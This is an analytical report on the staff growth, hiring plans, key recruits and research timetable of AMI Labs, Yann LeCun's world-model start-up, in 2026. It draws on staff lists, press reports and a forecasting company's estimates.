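"About a dozen" may be slightly low, or may leave out the founders. The six co-founders and the four people in Singapore, none of them co-founders, already make ten. That leaves only two more people across Paris, New York and Montreal, but the French Tech Journal's staff list describes four others as part of the founding team: Delong Chen in Paris, and David Fan, Bingyi Kang and Sean Nguyen in New York. Some of them may have arrived after the announcement, since start-ups use "founding" loosely. If the dozen excluded the co-founders, the total was about 18.

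Dividing the money raised by the number of employees shows how early investors bought in:

$1.03 billion / 12 ≈ $86 million per employee

With 10 employees the figure is $103 million, and with 18 it is $57 million. All three figures are very large for a company that, as Bloomberg noted, was less than three months old.

AMI would need many years to spend that much on salaries. If each employee cost $1 million a year, including tax and office space, a team of 50 would cost $50 million a year, and the seed round would last about 20 years. At $3 million each, it would still last almost seven years. Sacra names computing power and talent as AMI's two main costs, and computing power could easily become the larger one. AMI could afford far more people than it planned to recruit, so the limit on hiring was the number of suitable people it could find and persuade to join.

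### The hiring plans

LeCun told AFP that AMI would hire 20 to 30 people in the very short term, according to The Sun Daily, which would bring its staff from a dozen to between 32 and 42. Sacra reported a target of 30 to 50 people within six months, and IO+ reported a target of 50 over the same period. These plans are compatible, and the six-month targets were due around 10 September.

Reaching 50 would have taken 38 hires in six months, or more than six a month. That is fast for a company that recruits from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have to give notice, move country or finish a degree first. AMI also wanted to expand the Singapore office to 20 people by March 2027.

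In the spring, AMI also advertised for a human resources post in Paris and for its first recruiter in the United States, who would cover New York and Montreal, according to The French Tech Journal. One recruiter in Paris is unusually senior, having been chief people officer of Oyster, a company that helps employers hire staff abroad, and vice-president of people at the database company ClickHouse, according to the journal's article *Marina Farthouat*. That experience is probably more useful to AMI than the title "recruiter" implies, because AMI has staff under four sets of employment laws.

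### The count by city

The latest full staff list available is from 17 June 2026. It has 27 names, including the leaders:

| Base | Leaders | Research and engineering | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| New York | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Montreal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris and New York (LeCun) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **All** | **7** | **16** | **4** | **27** |

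Twenty-seven is 15 more than a dozen, so by this count AMI had not yet made the 20 to 30 hires that LeCun expected very soon. But the list is weak evidence that AMI had fallen behind, because a copy from 16 May has the same 27 people. AMI may have hired nobody for a month, but more likely the French Tech Journal had not found the new hires.

The site compiles the list from public announcements and LinkedIn, and it missed at least one important person for most of a year. Giraut-Pierron, now vice-president of finance, started working for AMI in November 2025, a month before it was incorporated. The French Tech Journal reported this only in the autumn, after she updated her LinkedIn profile. Wancong Zhang, the H-JEPA author who became an intern in May, is also missing from the June list, perhaps because the site did not count interns as staff.

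The list can also be too long. People announce new jobs more readily than departures, so a former employee could stay on it for months. Research papers are no better a guide to who works at AMI. The French Tech Journal noted in October that Randall Balestriero, the Brown University professor who helped supervise H-JEPA, had given AMI as an affiliation on several papers but had not announced a job there.

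The 27 people may not all have been full-time employees, since LeCun still teaches in New York and three of the Paris researchers were doctoral students. Twenty-one of the 27 worked in research or engineering, including LeCun and the four other scientists on the leadership team. The remaining six were LeBrun, Solly and the operations staff, and nobody had a job title in sales.

### The main recruits outside Singapore

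AMI's early recruits came mostly from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The table lists some of the most experienced people it hired outside its leadership team.

| Name | Post at AMI | Base | Previous employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Jing | Head of pretraining | New York | OpenAI, FAIR |
| Christophe Tcheng | Vice-president of engineering | Paris | Meta, American Express Global Business Travel, Amadeus |
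| Sanghyun Woo | Member of technical staff | New York | Google DeepMind |
| Xingyi Zhou | Scientist | New York | Meta, Google |
| Matthew Muckley | Member of technical staff | New York | FAIR |
| David Fan | Member of technical staff | New York | FAIR |

Li is the only person on the June list whose biography mentions OpenAI. He had also been a postdoctoral researcher at FAIR in New York and co-founded Lightelligence, which develops chips that compute with light. Language models and world models learn from different data, but training either one requires keeping thousands of processors busy for weeks and noticing quickly when a run goes wrong. If Li did that work at OpenAI, AMI can use much of what he learned there.

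Tcheng's background is in management and large commercial systems. According to the French Tech Journal, he spent more than five years at Meta and earlier held several director-level posts at Amadeus, whose software handles bookings for airlines and travel agents. He and LeBrun both studied at École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris. A laboratory of 27 people seems too small to need an engineering vice-president with this record, but he would be useful if AMI later had to run a service that a factory or hospital relied on every day.

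At FAIR, Muckley worked on JEPA and two subjects further from robotics, fastMRI and neural compression. The fastMRI project used AI to produce medical scans from fewer measurements, which would shorten patients' time in the scanner. In neural compression, a network learns to store data in less space. Both involve deciding which details a system can lose without harm, which also comes up in designing a JEPA.

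Later recruits had a wider range of backgrounds. The 1 November version of the French Tech Journal's news feed lists a former FAIR scientist who worked on SAM 2 and SAM 3, models that trace the outline of any object in a picture or video. It also lists a New York researcher from Prescient Design, Genentech's AI drug-design group, and two assistant professors, one at Rice University in Texas and one at Imperial College London.

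Meta remained the most common source of hires. At least nine of the roughly two dozen newer profiles mention Meta or Facebook, and the real number may be higher because the feed shows only a line or two about each person. One former Meta researcher specialises in generating video, and another newcomer led work on video-generation models at Morphic. AMI's founder argues against generative models, but researchers who have trained video generators know how to collect and process huge amounts of video, which AMI also needs to do.

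AMI added both research and product skills in September. Peter Tong, one of the new arrivals, had defended his doctorate in computer science at New York University in April. Another, Yannick Loriot, is a software engineer with experience in mobile technology and an interest in products. Fung's wearable assistants would need this kind of engineering, although AMI has not said that Loriot is working on them.

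### Growth from July to December

Adding the newer profiles to the June list gives an estimate for the end of October:

27 + about 24 = about 51

This total is approximate. Many of the newer entries have no name, so one person could appear twice, and a few may be interns. If six of the 24 should not count, the total falls to 45. The French Tech Journal has probably also missed some people, which would raise the total.

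At the six-month deadline in September, the total was probably a little lower, because some of these people had not yet started. AMI had therefore very likely met the target of 30 to 50 that Sacra reported, but may have fallen slightly short of the 50 that IO+ reported. With 50 employees, the money raised is about $21 million per employee, a quarter of the March figure.

No official number is available to check this against. A June copy of the company's home page gives no total. *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, published by the forecasting company FutureSearch in August 2026, refers to a team of 30 to 50, but that matches the March target and may come from it. French companies usually report their average number of employees in their annual accounts, so AMI's 2026 accounts could eventually provide a firmer figure, at least for its staff in France.

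Giraut-Pierron's post was the clearest addition to AMI's management, although she had been there from the start. The French Tech Journal writes that she was officially a director general. An SAS's articles of association can let a director general sign contracts for the company, so she may have had more legal authority than most of the better-known leaders.

AMI is not known to have opened a fifth office, and the French Tech Journal still counted four in October. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, places the New York office in or near SoHo, in lower Manhattan, around the corner from the café where she interviewed LeCun.

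No departure from AMI had become public by early December. The French Tech Journal's feed lists many arrivals and no departures up to the end of October. That is fairly good evidence that no leader had left, since the site follows them closely, but a junior engineer could have left unnoticed outside the company. Most of the staff had been there for less than a year, so it was also early to expect many departures.

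In August, a few weeks after Extelligence collapsed, LeCun became a partner in 224 Ventures, a new firm with more than $100 million to invest in AI start-ups. He remained AMI's executive chairman. FutureSearch treated this as a mild risk to AMI's progress, because LeBrun already ran the company day to day. That seems reasonable, although LeBrun can't take over LeCun's role in setting the scientific direction.

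### The research timetable

LeBrun said that AMI needed at least 12 months of fundamental research before it could introduce real-world applications, according to IO+. Counted from the funding announcement, that would put the first applications in March 2027 at the earliest. LeCun estimated that talks with corporate partners would start in six to twelve months, or between September 2026 and March 2027. According to Sacra, AMI would continue training its models on video, then test specific applications with industrial partners.

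According to FutureSearch, LeCun told the BBC in July that AMI would keep refining its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. This was consistent with what LeBrun had said in March, so the schedule had not obviously slipped.

Rabbat was more guarded at the All In conference in September, where he declined to describe what AMI was preparing and said the company would talk about it when it was ready. He later said by email that AMI was in a research and building phase and was not publicly discussing a product or a timetable, according to Begeek's *World models* (2026).

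Begeek, a French technology site, interpreted AMI's silence about its first market as a strategy to keep OpenAI, Anthropic or another world-model company from entering it too. The article also gave a simpler explanation, that AMI had easy access to money and did not have to choose a market yet. It had shown interest in robotics, biomedicine, manufacturing and software for doctors, but was unlikely to pursue all of them. AMI was also only six months into a research phase of at least twelve, so it may not have had a product to announce.

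AMI can keep its products secret and still keep its promise of open research, because a company can publish how a model works without saying who will buy it. But Begeek quotes Alex de Vigan, the head of Physicl, which supplies data to world-model developers, as saying his company could build more useful data if it knew what those developers were working on. For instance, if a supplier knew that a customer wanted to control warehouse robots, it could record more boxes and fewer kitchens.

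By the end of October, the French Tech Journal's feed listed a partnership between AMI and G42, the Abu Dhabi company, to explore physical and industrial uses of AI. If the report is accurate, AMI had moved from talks to an agreement early in the period LeCun had given. Because the agreement is to explore uses, a working system in a factory could still be a long way off.

FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface was May 2028, with an 80 per cent chance of a date between March 2027 and January 2031. The range is wide because AMI has almost no record of releases. The forecast also depends on what counts as a release. The H-JEPA researchers published their code in October, two months after the forecast, but a manufacturer could not simply install it on a robot and use it.
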